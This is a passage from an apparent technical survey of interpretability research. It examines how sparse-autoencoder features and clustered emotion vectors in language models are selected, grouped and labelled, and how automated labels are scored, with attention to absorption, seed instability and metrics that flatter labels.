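| TopK, k = 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 | 5, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 1 and 1 | 5, 2, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 |

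All these designs can end up with dead features, which are never active on any text. Without a remedy, a dictionary can have far fewer working features than its nominal size. A feature with zero strength has no effect on the reconstruction, so training doesn't change it and it stays dead. TopK SAEs usually add a small extra loss to revive dead features. This loss trains some of them, typically 512 at a time, to rebuild whatever the reconstruction missed.

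### Picking out emotion features

A trained dictionary is an unlabelled list of features, so someone has to find the emotion features in it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) reports that researchers mostly read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, browse features one at a time, or search written descriptions of them. Dictionaries now often contain hundreds of thousands or millions of features, so people can inspect only a small fraction.

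A quicker way is to run words or texts with known emotions through the SAE and keep the features that respond. This reintroduces human categories, which the SAE's training didn't use, so the result depends on which emotions the researchers chose and how they matched features to them.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, took this approach for 26 emotions in English and Chinese. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and a database of the words people associate with a given cue word. For "joy", they kept up to ten associated words whose SAE features most resembled those of "joy". Every feature active on any of these words counted as a joy feature.

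This criterion is very loose, because a feature that responds to nouns or short words would qualify as easily as one that responds to fear. In a Gemma dictionary of 16,384 features, it selected 8,249 for English emotions and 7,947 for Chinese ones, about half the dictionary each time. It selected 986 for fear alone.

The researchers then tried to predict human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. The features selected in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full dictionary did, and better than the features selected in neither. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, and predictions were less accurate across languages than within one. This is decent evidence that the shared features contain emotional information. The comparison with the unselected features is less convincing, because those did not activate on any of the emotion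 words and may simply respond less to isolated words.

To steer the models, Wu and colleagues narrowed each set of features with a mathematical factorisation, which reduced fear from 986 features to 45, and added the remaining features' directions to the model's activations. Across the six emotions they measured, Gemma needed about 40 features per emotion and Llama about 4. When both models wrote sentences about a set of 400 neutral words, a separate emotion classifier scored the intended emotion higher as the steering grew stronger. Results varied in freer conversation. Gemma called a moving painting an insult when steered towards anger, but when steered towards amusement it only hoped that a sold-out product would come back into stock.

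Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, used a much stricter selection. They ran 9,870 texts, labelled with the writers' own reported emotions, through seven Gemma and Llama models. Each prompt ended by asking for the implied emotion, and they recorded the features active on its last token in every layer. The selection had four steps:

1. Drop features active on fewer than 1% of the texts, and keep the top 10% by average strength for each emotion.
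2. Set each remaining feature to zero and measure how much the model's score for each of the six emotion words changes.
3. Keep features whose effects are concentrated on particular emotions.
4. Remove the strongest of these together, in growing groups, and stop when adding more makes little difference.

The third step uses normalised entropy. If p(e) is the share of a feature's total effect that falls on emotion e, then

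entropy = −Σ p(e) log p(e) / log 6

A feature that affects only fear has an entropy of 0, and one that affects all six emotions equally has an entropy of 1. A feature that affects only anger and disgust, in equal measure, has an entropy of about 0.39. Shu and colleagues fitted two overlapping groups to the entropies and kept the features in the lower group, so a feature that affects more than one emotion could still be kept.

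An average of 251 features per model passed selection, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion. Fear had the fewest and strongest features. Disgust had more features, but they were weaker and overlapped with those for anger. On average, 12% of the features selected for either emotion were selected for both. The strengths of disgust and anger features were also correlated across texts (r = 0.48). When the researchers copied disgust features from one text into another, the model often answered "anger" instead of "disgust".

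Surprise and joy also overlapped, by 5%, with a correlation of 0.30. This could be because some features represent joyful surprise, or because people who report joy are often surprised. Shu and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity for disgust, since each text has only one label and a disgusted writer may also be angry.

The selected features influence the models' answers. In Gemma 2 9B, removing them from one of the last layers changed up to about 80% of correct answers, compared with under 20% in the earliest layer where they appeared. Shu and colleagues also trained one multiplier for each selected feature, which raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) from 0.60 to 0.70 and the score for disgust from 0.42 to 0.68. The gain was about as large on texts without the words most strongly associated with each label, so obvious vocabulary cannot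 explain all of it.

It is less clear what these features represent. The selection method favours any feature that makes the model more likely to produce the word "fear", and the effects are stronger in layers closer to the output. Some features in later layers may therefore represent the answer "fear" rather than fear in the text. The study provides good evidence about how models answer this question, but weaker evidence about how they represent emotion when they aren't asked about it.

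A small exploratory analysis of Gemma 3 1B shows how selecting features can create a pattern by itself. The analyst trained an SAE with 2,304 features on 14,252 tokens from 24 generated stories, two for each of 12 emotions. Across all features, the emotions looked almost identical, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99. After the analyst kept only the features exclusive to one emotion, every cosine was exactly 0, because two lists that share no active feature always have a dot product of 0. The result therefore does not show that the model keeps emotions apart. With two stories per emotion, an exclusive feature could just as well reflect a character or a setting.

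### Feature splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Both are easy to understand, and together they cover the broad concept of words starting with L. This kind of splitting mainly means that a concept has no single right number of features.

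Feature absorption causes more trouble. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell it. A second feature, specific to "short", carried that information instead. The "starts with S" component of its direction was only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the second feature was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of spelling information. Removing this feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers took the spelling component out of its direction, removing the feature had no significant effect.

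Absorption follows from the same arithmetic as the joyful surprise example. Suppose every fearful text is also negative, and the model represents negativity as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for fear. A fearful activation is then (1, 1). Separate features for negativity and fear would rebuild it with a total strength of 2, while a single feature of length 1 pointing along (1, 1) needs a strength of about 1.41. The dictionary that needs the least total strength therefore has a fear feature that includes negativity, and a "negative emotion" feature that is inactive whenever fear is present.

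Someone reading the top examples for that second feature would see sad, angry and disgusted passages and conclude that the label was correct, because top examples do not show where a feature does not activate. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple hierarchy like this one. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

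Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known attempt at a fix. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged 65,536 features in order and required the first 2,048 to rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on:

loss = ‖x − x̂(2,048)‖² + ‖x − x̂(6,144)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(65,536)‖²

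Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features. If "negative emotion" is among the first 2,048 features and fear is not, the smallest group cannot rebuild a fearful activation well unless "negative emotion" is active. The SAE computes each feature's strength only once and uses it in every group, so "negative emotion" stays active even in the larger groups that include the fear feature.

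In Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It also needed one feature per first letter on average, instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations rather than 72%, and training took about 50% longer. That seems a worthwhile tradeoff for anyone who wants to label features. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective rather than a basic limit of SAEs.

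The absorption rates all come from spelling, where the right answer is known for every token. Emotions can't be checked this way, so it is unclear how much of this improvement carries over to them. The groups also impose an order from broad to specific, which suits "negative emotion" and "fear" better than "joy" and "surprise", since neither of those includes the other.

### Different sizes, different dictionaries

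Leask and colleagues moved features between SAEs of different sizes to test whether a larger dictionary simply contains everything in a smaller one plus some extra detail. If adding a feature from the larger SAE improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the feature supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

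In an SAE with 1,536 features for GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete. Other features in the larger SAE each resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features.

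Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to take such combinations apart. This "meta-SAE" was trained to rebuild each of 49,152 feature directions from about four of the 2,304 directions in its own dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

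The decomposition accounts for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts do not fully make up the features. Even so, it is hard to regard an SAE feature as a basic unit of the model when another SAE can divide it further. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. A model may therefore appear to have one feature for sadness, or separate ones for grief and homesickness, depending on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

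### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Dictionaries can differ even when their size and training data are the same. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. Features have no natural order, so they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine. They counted a feature as shared if matching by reading vector and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

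By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

The unmatched features were harder to describe on average than the shared ones, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains one SAE and finds no feature for an emotion therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks one, because training with another seed might have produced it.

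Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, consider this pessimism excessive. They want researchers to report consistency routinely, and propose a score for it:

consistency = average of |cosine| over all matched pairs of features

TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language-model activations, and closely matched features tended to have similar descriptions. On artificial data with 16 known directions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for recovering the true directions, compared with 0.63 for the original design.

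A score of 0.80 is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had cosines of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass the 0.7 threshold. The two teams differ on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that the original design with its strength penalty gave more consistent features than TopK. The artificial data may explain part of this difference. The SAE trained on it had exactly as many features as there were true directions, and k was set to the true number of active directions, but nobody knows either number for a language model.

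More training data also helps SAEs find the same features across runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features strictly matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so good reconstruction is almost no evidence that another training run would find the same features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee the same features across runs or levels of sparsity either.

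Ghosh and colleagues also show mathematically that more data makes two SAEs converge only if a single dictionary is best and training can find it. The joyful surprise example suggests why there may be no single best dictionary. One SAE could learn surprise and joy, and another could learn surprise and joyful surprise. Both pairs of directions lie in the same plane, and both can rebuild any activation between surprise and joyful surprise, such as (4, 3). The second pair cannot rebuild joy without surprise, because strengths cannot be negative, but this adds little error if such activations are rare in the data. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence for something similar in real SAEs, where the features that change between seeds tend to fall within small subspaces that stay the same. If so, the plane is a more reliable finding than any one direction in it, and a label on a single feature may describe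 only one of several ways to divide up the plane.

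## Grouping directions and naming the groups

Sorting directions into groups and naming the groups, rather than each direction, makes sense if a group can be a safer finding than any one direction in it. But grouping methods return groups from any set of vectors, even random ones, so a list of named groups is not by itself evidence that the groups are meaningful.

### Four ways to arrange 171 vectors

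Sofroniew and colleagues first computed the cosine similarity between every pair of their 171 emotion vectors. The 14,535 pairs fill a square table with one row and one column per emotion. Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had high values, and opposites, such as joy and sadness, had negative values. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found a cosine similarity of 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared".

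Hierarchical clustering makes such a table easier to read by placing similar rows next to each other. It starts with each vector as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. The merges form a tree, which can be cut at different heights to give a few large groups or many small ones. Sofroniew and colleagues used such a tree to order the rows of their table.

For the groups themselves they used k-means, which needs the number of groups, k, in advance. It places k centres at random, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each round lowers

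total = sum over all emotions of ‖v(e) − centre of its group‖²

but different random starts can end in different groupings. Sofroniew and colleagues tried several values of k and reported k = 10, which gave groups they could interpret. One held joy, excitement and elation, and another held anger, hostility and frustration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then named the groups, with names such as "Exuberant Joy" and "Fear and Overwhelm".

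Principal component analysis gives each emotion a position along a few axes instead of a group. Here the principal components are computed from the emotion vectors rather than from neutral dialogues, and the position of emotion e on the first axis is v(e) · p₁. In Claude, the first axis explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. (The axis labels in the same study give 27% and 14%.) Claude's correlations of 0.81 with human valence ratings and 0.66 with arousal ratings are based on these axes and cover the 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 study. Nearly 60% of the variance among the emotion vectors is not explained by these valence and arousal axes.

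UMAP plots the vectors in two dimensions. It links each vector to its nearest neighbours and looks for a layout that keeps linked points close together. It doesn't preserve distances, so the size of a cluster and the space around it mean very little. A wide gap between joy and anger in a UMAP plot is not evidence of a gap in activation space. Choi and Weber, in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, chose their UMAP settings using trustworthiness, a score that falls when the plot places points side by side that were not neighbours in the original data. The score doesn't measure whether the gaps in the plot are accurate.

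### Why a sanity check proves little

Sofroniew and colleagues call these results a sanity check, since even an embedding of the emotion words alone might produce a similar structure. People use "afraid" and "scared" in similar sentences, so any list of numbers computed from a word's surroundings will tend to be similar for the two. If the emotion vectors had not grouped sensibly, something would have been wrong with the extraction. But we would expect sensible groups whether the model had a general concept of fear or the vectors mostly reflected the vocabulary of frightening stories.

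Hollowell's replication measured how much of the grouping is already present in Gemma's token embeddings, before the model's first layer runs. The same recipe, applied to the embeddings, gave "afraid" and "scared" a cosine of 0.960. Hollowell then compared the ten groups from the embeddings with the ten from layer 31 using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on putting a pair of emotions together or apart, corrected for chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The embeddings scored 0.481 against layer 31. Repeated runs of k-means on layer 31, differing only in their random start, scored 0.686 against each other on average and 0.467 at worst. By this measure, the embeddings' grouping was about as close to the layer-31 grouping as the two least similar layer-31 runs were to each other.

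Hollowell measured which vectors rise and fall together over 831,703 tokens of ordinary documents from outside the stories. The pattern closely matched the table of cosines (r = 0.907). Much of that agreement follows from arithmetic, because two directions with a cosine of 0.987 give almost the same dot product with nearly any activation, whatever the directions represent.

### The choices behind a grouping

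The number of groups is the most obvious choice. A common guide is the silhouette score, which compares a, a point's average distance to the rest of its own group, with b, its average distance to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette score near 1 means a compact, well-separated group. Suppose six emotions lie along a line, with terrified at −5, afraid at −4, gloomy at −3, sad at −2, happy at 5 and joyful at 6. Splitting them into negative and positive gives an average score of 0.84. Splitting fear from sadness as well lowers the average to 0.60, because those two groups are close together. The finer split scores lower even though it also follows the order of the points and matches a real difference in meaning.

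Something similar may happen in real models. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) clustered model activations for 36,308 Reddit comments rather than emotion vectors. The comments came from GoEmotions, which has 27 emotion labels plus neutral. In all seven open models they tested, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters (k = 2), which separated positive from negative comments with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%. The activations still held finer distinctions, since linear probes recovered the 28 labels with an average F1 of 0.36 to 0.40. Neither Sofroniew and colleagues nor Hollowell report silhouette scores for the 171 vectors, so it looks like they chose ten families for convenience rather than by measurement.

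The groups also depend on the random start. Agreement between runs averaged 0.686, which means that many emotions near a boundary change groups. Hollowell found that "infatuated", "paranoid" and "bored" were among the least stable, while the cores of joy, anger and fear stayed together. Gemma's groups agreed with Claude's published ones at 0.660 on average, so the two models differed little more than two runs on Gemma did. Even so, Claude's "Despair and Shame" covered parts of two Gemma families. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) extended the test to six Gemma 2 models and found agreement between runs of 0.66 to 0.72. In each model, seven or eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own group. The cores of the families are therefore fairly stable, but the placement of an emotion near a border doesn't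 mean much.

The choice of emotion words affects which groups appear. The list includes "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified", and these near-synonyms almost guarantee a tight fear group. The list also affects the axes. Hollowell, for example, could not reproduce the arousal result from the 45 rated emotions alone. Resampling the stories barely changed Gemma's valence correlation of 0.72 (a standard deviation of 0.003), but resampling the 45 emotions gave a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.85. The choice of emotions is therefore a much larger source of uncertainty than the choice of stories, and adding more stories would not reduce it.

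Researchers often justify their choice of layer by showing that the table of cosines looks similar across layers. This is weak evidence, because even the table from Gemma's token embeddings had a similarity of 0.88 to the one from layer 31. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of the vectors in Gemma-4-E4B changed smoothly from layer to layer, even through the layers where the model's valence correlation collapsed. An axis can therefore lose its meaning without much change in the overall arrangement.

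Results also depend on how researchers reduce a text's activations to a single vector and which clustering method they use. Iyer and colleagues compared their clusters with the GoEmotions labels using adjusted mutual information, another agreement index that corrects for chance. In their smallest model, the score was 0.171 with the activation at the last position of the prompt and 0.045 with an average over the comment's tokens. Across all seven models, the best scores were between 0.17 and 0.21, which is well above chance but far from a match. Emotions from the same broad family tended to share clusters under k-means, but less strongly and less consistently under hierarchical clustering.

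Activations can also group by writing style. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used texts rich in emotional keywords and texts written in a clinical style. In the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the silhouette was 0.117 for grouping by style and 0.044 for grouping by emotion. In the instruction-tuned version, emotion had the higher silhouette, at 0.091 compared with 0.066 for style. All four values are low, so neither grouping forms clearly separate clusters.

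| Choice | Available check | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Silhouette at each k | Iyer and colleagues |
| Random start | Agreement between runs | Hollowell; Iyer and colleagues |
| Distance or clustering method | Repeat with another | Iyer and colleagues; Choi and Weber |
| Layer | Compare the geometry across layers | Sofroniew and colleagues; Hollowell; van der Ben and colleagues |
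| Word list | Resample or shorten the list | Hollowell |
| Reference taxonomy | Agreement with fixed labels | Iyer and colleagues |
| Group names | Blind naming | None of these studies |

The last row bears most directly on labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories, supplied the activations and named the groups. A namer who reads a list such as "sad, gloomy, melancholy" can produce a fitting name without any information about the model. In a blind test, the namer would see only passages that project strongly onto a group's average vector, with the emotion words hidden, and someone else would try to match the names to the groups. Including random groups would show how often the namer finds a theme where there is none.

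### Circles and V shapes

Other researchers have looked for valence and arousal with different methods. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, built vectors for the 27 GoEmotions emotions in three open models and had each model rate the valence and arousal of the 27 words. They then used ridge regression to find the mix of principal components that best reproduced the ratings:

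minimise ‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

Here Z contains the emotions' positions on the components, y the ratings, and β the weights. The second term keeps the weights small. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component tracked valence at 0.89, but no single component tracked arousal above 0.54. The fitted combinations of components reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

Those last two figures are inflated, because a regression that can adjust several weights to match 27 ratings will fit fairly well even if the ratings are scrambled. Sun and colleagues also ran a harder test, projecting 44,728 single words onto the two axes and comparing the positions with human ratings. The figure for valence was still 0.71, but arousal fell to 0.23. They suggest that arousal depends on a situation, which an isolated word doesn't supply. That is plausible, but the arousal axis still has much weaker support.

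They also report that the emotions form a circle, as in the circumplex model from psychology. Their measure of circularity divides the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so the ring is reasonably visible in Llama but hard to distinguish from a disc in Qwen3-14B, the largest model.

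Choi and Weber found that emotions formed a V instead. They defined the distance between two emotions as the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell them apart, then used multidimensional scaling to place the emotions on a plane while preserving those distances as closely as possible. In both Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, neutral lay at the point of the V, with positive emotions along one arm and negative ones along the other. To test the layout, they rotated and scaled it to fit human ratings of 17 emotions, then repeated the fit 2,000 times with the emotion names shuffled. The real layout fitted significantly better than the shuffled ones in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

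The two shapes may not conflict. Human ratings form a V when very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions are both more arousing than neutral ones. Sun and colleagues subtracted the neutral average and analysed only the 27 emotions, which leaves out the neutral point at the bottom of the V. Both shapes are also two-dimensional views of data with many more dimensions. Choi and Weber estimate that the distances between their 20 emotions in Gemma spread over about 17 dimensions, out of a possible 19. This is partly due to their distance measure. Gemma's classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy, so most emotions came out at nearly the same distance from each other, and more than three equidistant points cannot fit on a plane.

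The second axis does not always look like arousal. Hollowell notes that *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports leading components that resemble valence and dominance, which is roughly how much in control a person feels.

### Which human categories?

Agreement with a human taxonomy of emotions is only as informative as the taxonomy, and psychologists have not agreed on one. Paul Ekman and others hold that people have a small set of basic emotions, such as anger, fear and disgust. James Russell treats valence and arousal as the underlying dimensions. On this view, a person has a continuous background feeling, which becomes an emotion when the person attributes it to a cause. Sun and colleagues give the example of a pleasant, excited state that becomes "surprise" once the person connects it to an unexpected gift. Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people construct emotions afresh each time from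 the situation and the concepts their culture provides, so two episodes of anger need not share a single pattern.

GoEmotions has a version of this problem, because its 28 categories can also be grouped into seven Ekman-style families or four sentiment classes. Iyer and colleagues needed 13 to 17 clusters to get within 5% of their best agreement with the 28 labels, but only three to six for the seven families and two to four for sentiment. Researchers who each tested only one of these taxonomies would reach different conclusions about how finely the model divides emotions.

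The geometry gives some support to each view but does not settle which is right. The borders between groups are soft, whereas distinct basic emotions should leave gaps. Two dimensions account for about 41% of the variation in Claude, though they should account for most of it if the dimensional view is correct. K-means would divide even a perfectly smooth cloud of points into ten groups, so its results cannot decide the question. Because the models learned from human writing, their geometry is at best evidence about how people write about emotions.

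Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, use the constructed view to dispute the claim that Claude has "functional emotions". They argue that distinct, consistent vectors count as evidence of distinct emotional states only if each emotion has a reliable neural signature. As evidence that human emotions lack such signatures, they cite a meta-analysis by Kristen Lindquist and colleagues of hundreds of brain-imaging studies, which found no consistent and specific brain regions for individual emotions. They also cite later work in which neural patterns varied between people and between episodes of the same emotion. They therefore see a uniform fear vector as a learned representation of the meaning of "fear", rather than a state that works as fear does.

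This is a fair objection to treating the vectors as emotional states, but the uniformity comes largely from the method. Averaging 1,200 stories per emotion always produces one vector, however much the stories differ. Single texts vary widely. When Iyer and colleagues sorted comments into 28 clusters, two comments with the same emotion label fell in the same cluster only 14% to 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for two comments with emotions from different families. Some of that scatter must come from noisy labels and the clustering itself. Still, an average pattern with widely varying instances is fairly close to what Goldenberg and Gross describe in humans.

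Choi and Weber applied their method to brainwave recordings from 123 people watching emotional video clips. They found a similar V, but caution that this is not evidence of a shared encoding. The classifiers may also have learned to recognise particular clips, since there were only 28 for nine emotions.

Goldenberg and Gross's second argument doesn't depend on geometry. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They see nothing comparable in Claude, whose computation has the same fixed structure on every pass. They would accept evidence of sustained changes in how a model processes information, and don't require a body or conscious feeling. A transformer's attention weights change with the text, so researchers could measure whether a "fear" direction narrows them.

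### Maps of SAE features

The same grouping methods apply to SAE features, but there are far more features to compare. A dictionary of 36,864 features has about 679 million pairs, too many to read as a table of cosines. Marcílio-Jr and Eler built a browsable map, Concept Explorer, for a dictionary of this size trained on the small open model SmolLM2. For each feature, they collected the 16 passages that activated it most and had GPT5-mini write a short description. A text-embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors, and a hierarchical version of UMAP arranged the vectors on a page. The top level shows a limited number of landmark features, and selecting one reveals the features around it. An analyst then named whole regions, such as "Programming, glyphs, and emojis".

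This map groups features by the wording of their descriptions, not by their directions in the model. Two features with almost the same direction can end up far apart on the map if GPT5-mini described them differently. The region names are also imprecise. One feature in "Programming, glyphs, and emojis" responds to file extensions and command-line keywords, but also to "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Concept Explorer treats isolated points as candidates for rare concepts, which is risky because the layout does not preserve distances.

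Errors in the descriptions can also create false concepts. The prompt to GPT5-mini marked each activating token with double angle brackets. Several descriptions treat these brackets as part of the original text, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler list bracket-shaped "placeholder markers" among the concepts the map revealed. That group is probably an artefact of the prompt. Grouping the features by their decoder directions instead would keep such errors out of the layout, but the descriptions would still contain them.

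## Writing a label and scoring it

Even a modest dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so language models usually write the labels, which is called automated interpretation. One model reads passages on which a feature fires, meaning it is active on at least one token, and writes a short label. A second model reads the label and predicts where the feature will fire in new passages. The researcher scores these predictions against the real activations. A high score means the label helps to predict the feature on the test passages, so the score depends on which passages the researcher chooses.

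### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method for single neurons. GPT-4 wrote the labels and then simulated each neuron. Given only the label, it predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths p and the real strengths a:

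score = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ (aᵢ − ā)²)

where p̄ and ā are averages. Suppose a neuron labelled "anger" has strengths of 0, 6, 0, 2 and 8 on the words "he slammed the door angrily", and the model predicts 0, 5, 0, 0 and 10. The score is 0.95. Doubling every prediction would not change it, because correlation ignores scale.

GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but that is only about 0.3% of them, and the vast majority scored poorly. The low scores were partly due to GPT-4's labelling and partly due to polysemantic neurons, which no short label fits.

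SAE features are easier to label, but simulating millions of them takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens through each SAE. To label each feature, they showed 40 short passages to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. They instructed the model not to mention the markers. The same instruction might have prevented the false "placeholder markers" in Concept Explorer. Rare features are a problem for this method. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 30% fired no more than 200 times on the sample, including 15% that never fired.

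In detection, the scoring model reads a few passages at a time and decides which ones the feature fires on. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model decides whether they fit the label. Both use the same formula:

accuracy = (correct "yes" answers + correct "no" answers) / all answers

Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 that did not. The median score was about 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both.

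The table compares the three methods. The costs are for scoring 100 passages per feature with Llama 70B. The last column gives the correlation between each method's scores and people's ratings of how well 81 labels fitted the passages.

| Method | What the model predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Strength on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
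| Detection | Whether the feature fires in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens fit the label | $676 | 0.69 |

Scores for the same label can differ widely between methods. One feature activates on words such as "is" in certain formal sentences, and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scoring model could recognise such verbs when they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because the label was too vague about the kind of sentence. Another label, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scoring model could tell a web address from other text but could not predict which parts of the address would activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method.

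### Why a balanced test flatters a label

Most SAE features fire rarely, but detection and fuzzing usually test a feature's label on equal numbers of passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't. This balance can make a mediocre label score well.

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages. Someone labels it "anger", and a model using this label predicts that it will fire on 150 passages. It is right about 60 of them. Then

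precision = correct predictions / all predicted = 60 / 150 = 0.40

recall = correct predictions / all firing passages = 60 / 100 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.48

More than half of the passages the label picks out are silent. If the same label is tested on 100 firing and 100 silent passages, it still picks out 60 of the firing ones. In the full collection it wrongly picked out 90 of 9,900 silent passages, or 0.9%, so it will wrongly pick out about one of the 100 silent passages in this test. Its accuracy is then (60 + 99) / 200, or about 80%.

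A broader label can do even better on the balanced test. Suppose "negative emotion" picks out 90 of the firing passages but also 990 silent ones:

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on all 10,000 | Accuracy on balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anger" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 98.7% | 80% |
| "Negative emotion" | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 90.0% | 90% |
| Never predicts firing | undefined | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 50% |

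The label "negative emotion" scores highest on the balanced test, although 11 out of 12 passages it picks out are false positives. Plain accuracy on the full collection is no better as a measure, because never predicting firing gets the highest score. "Anger" ranks first only on F1.

Researchers know how often each feature fires, so they could correct the balanced result for it:

precision = recall × rate / (recall × rate + false alarms × (1 − rate))

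Here "rate" is the share of passages on which the feature fires, and "false alarms" is the share of silent passages that the label wrongly picks out. The false-alarm share is hard to measure accurately enough. In a sample of 100 silent passages, the "anger" label would produce no false alarms about 40% of the time, giving an estimated precision of 1. Two false alarms would lower the estimate to 0.23. A reliable estimate requires thousands of silent passages per feature, which would remove much of the efficiency that made detection and fuzzing attractive.

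The score also depends on which silent passages are used. Random ones are mostly about unrelated topics, so testing a label such as "anger" only requires telling angry passages from recipes and sports results. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking silent passages from features with similar directions, which for an anger feature would mean passages about disgust or frustration. They cite work in which a significant fraction of labels were not specific enough to distinguish such features.

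### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

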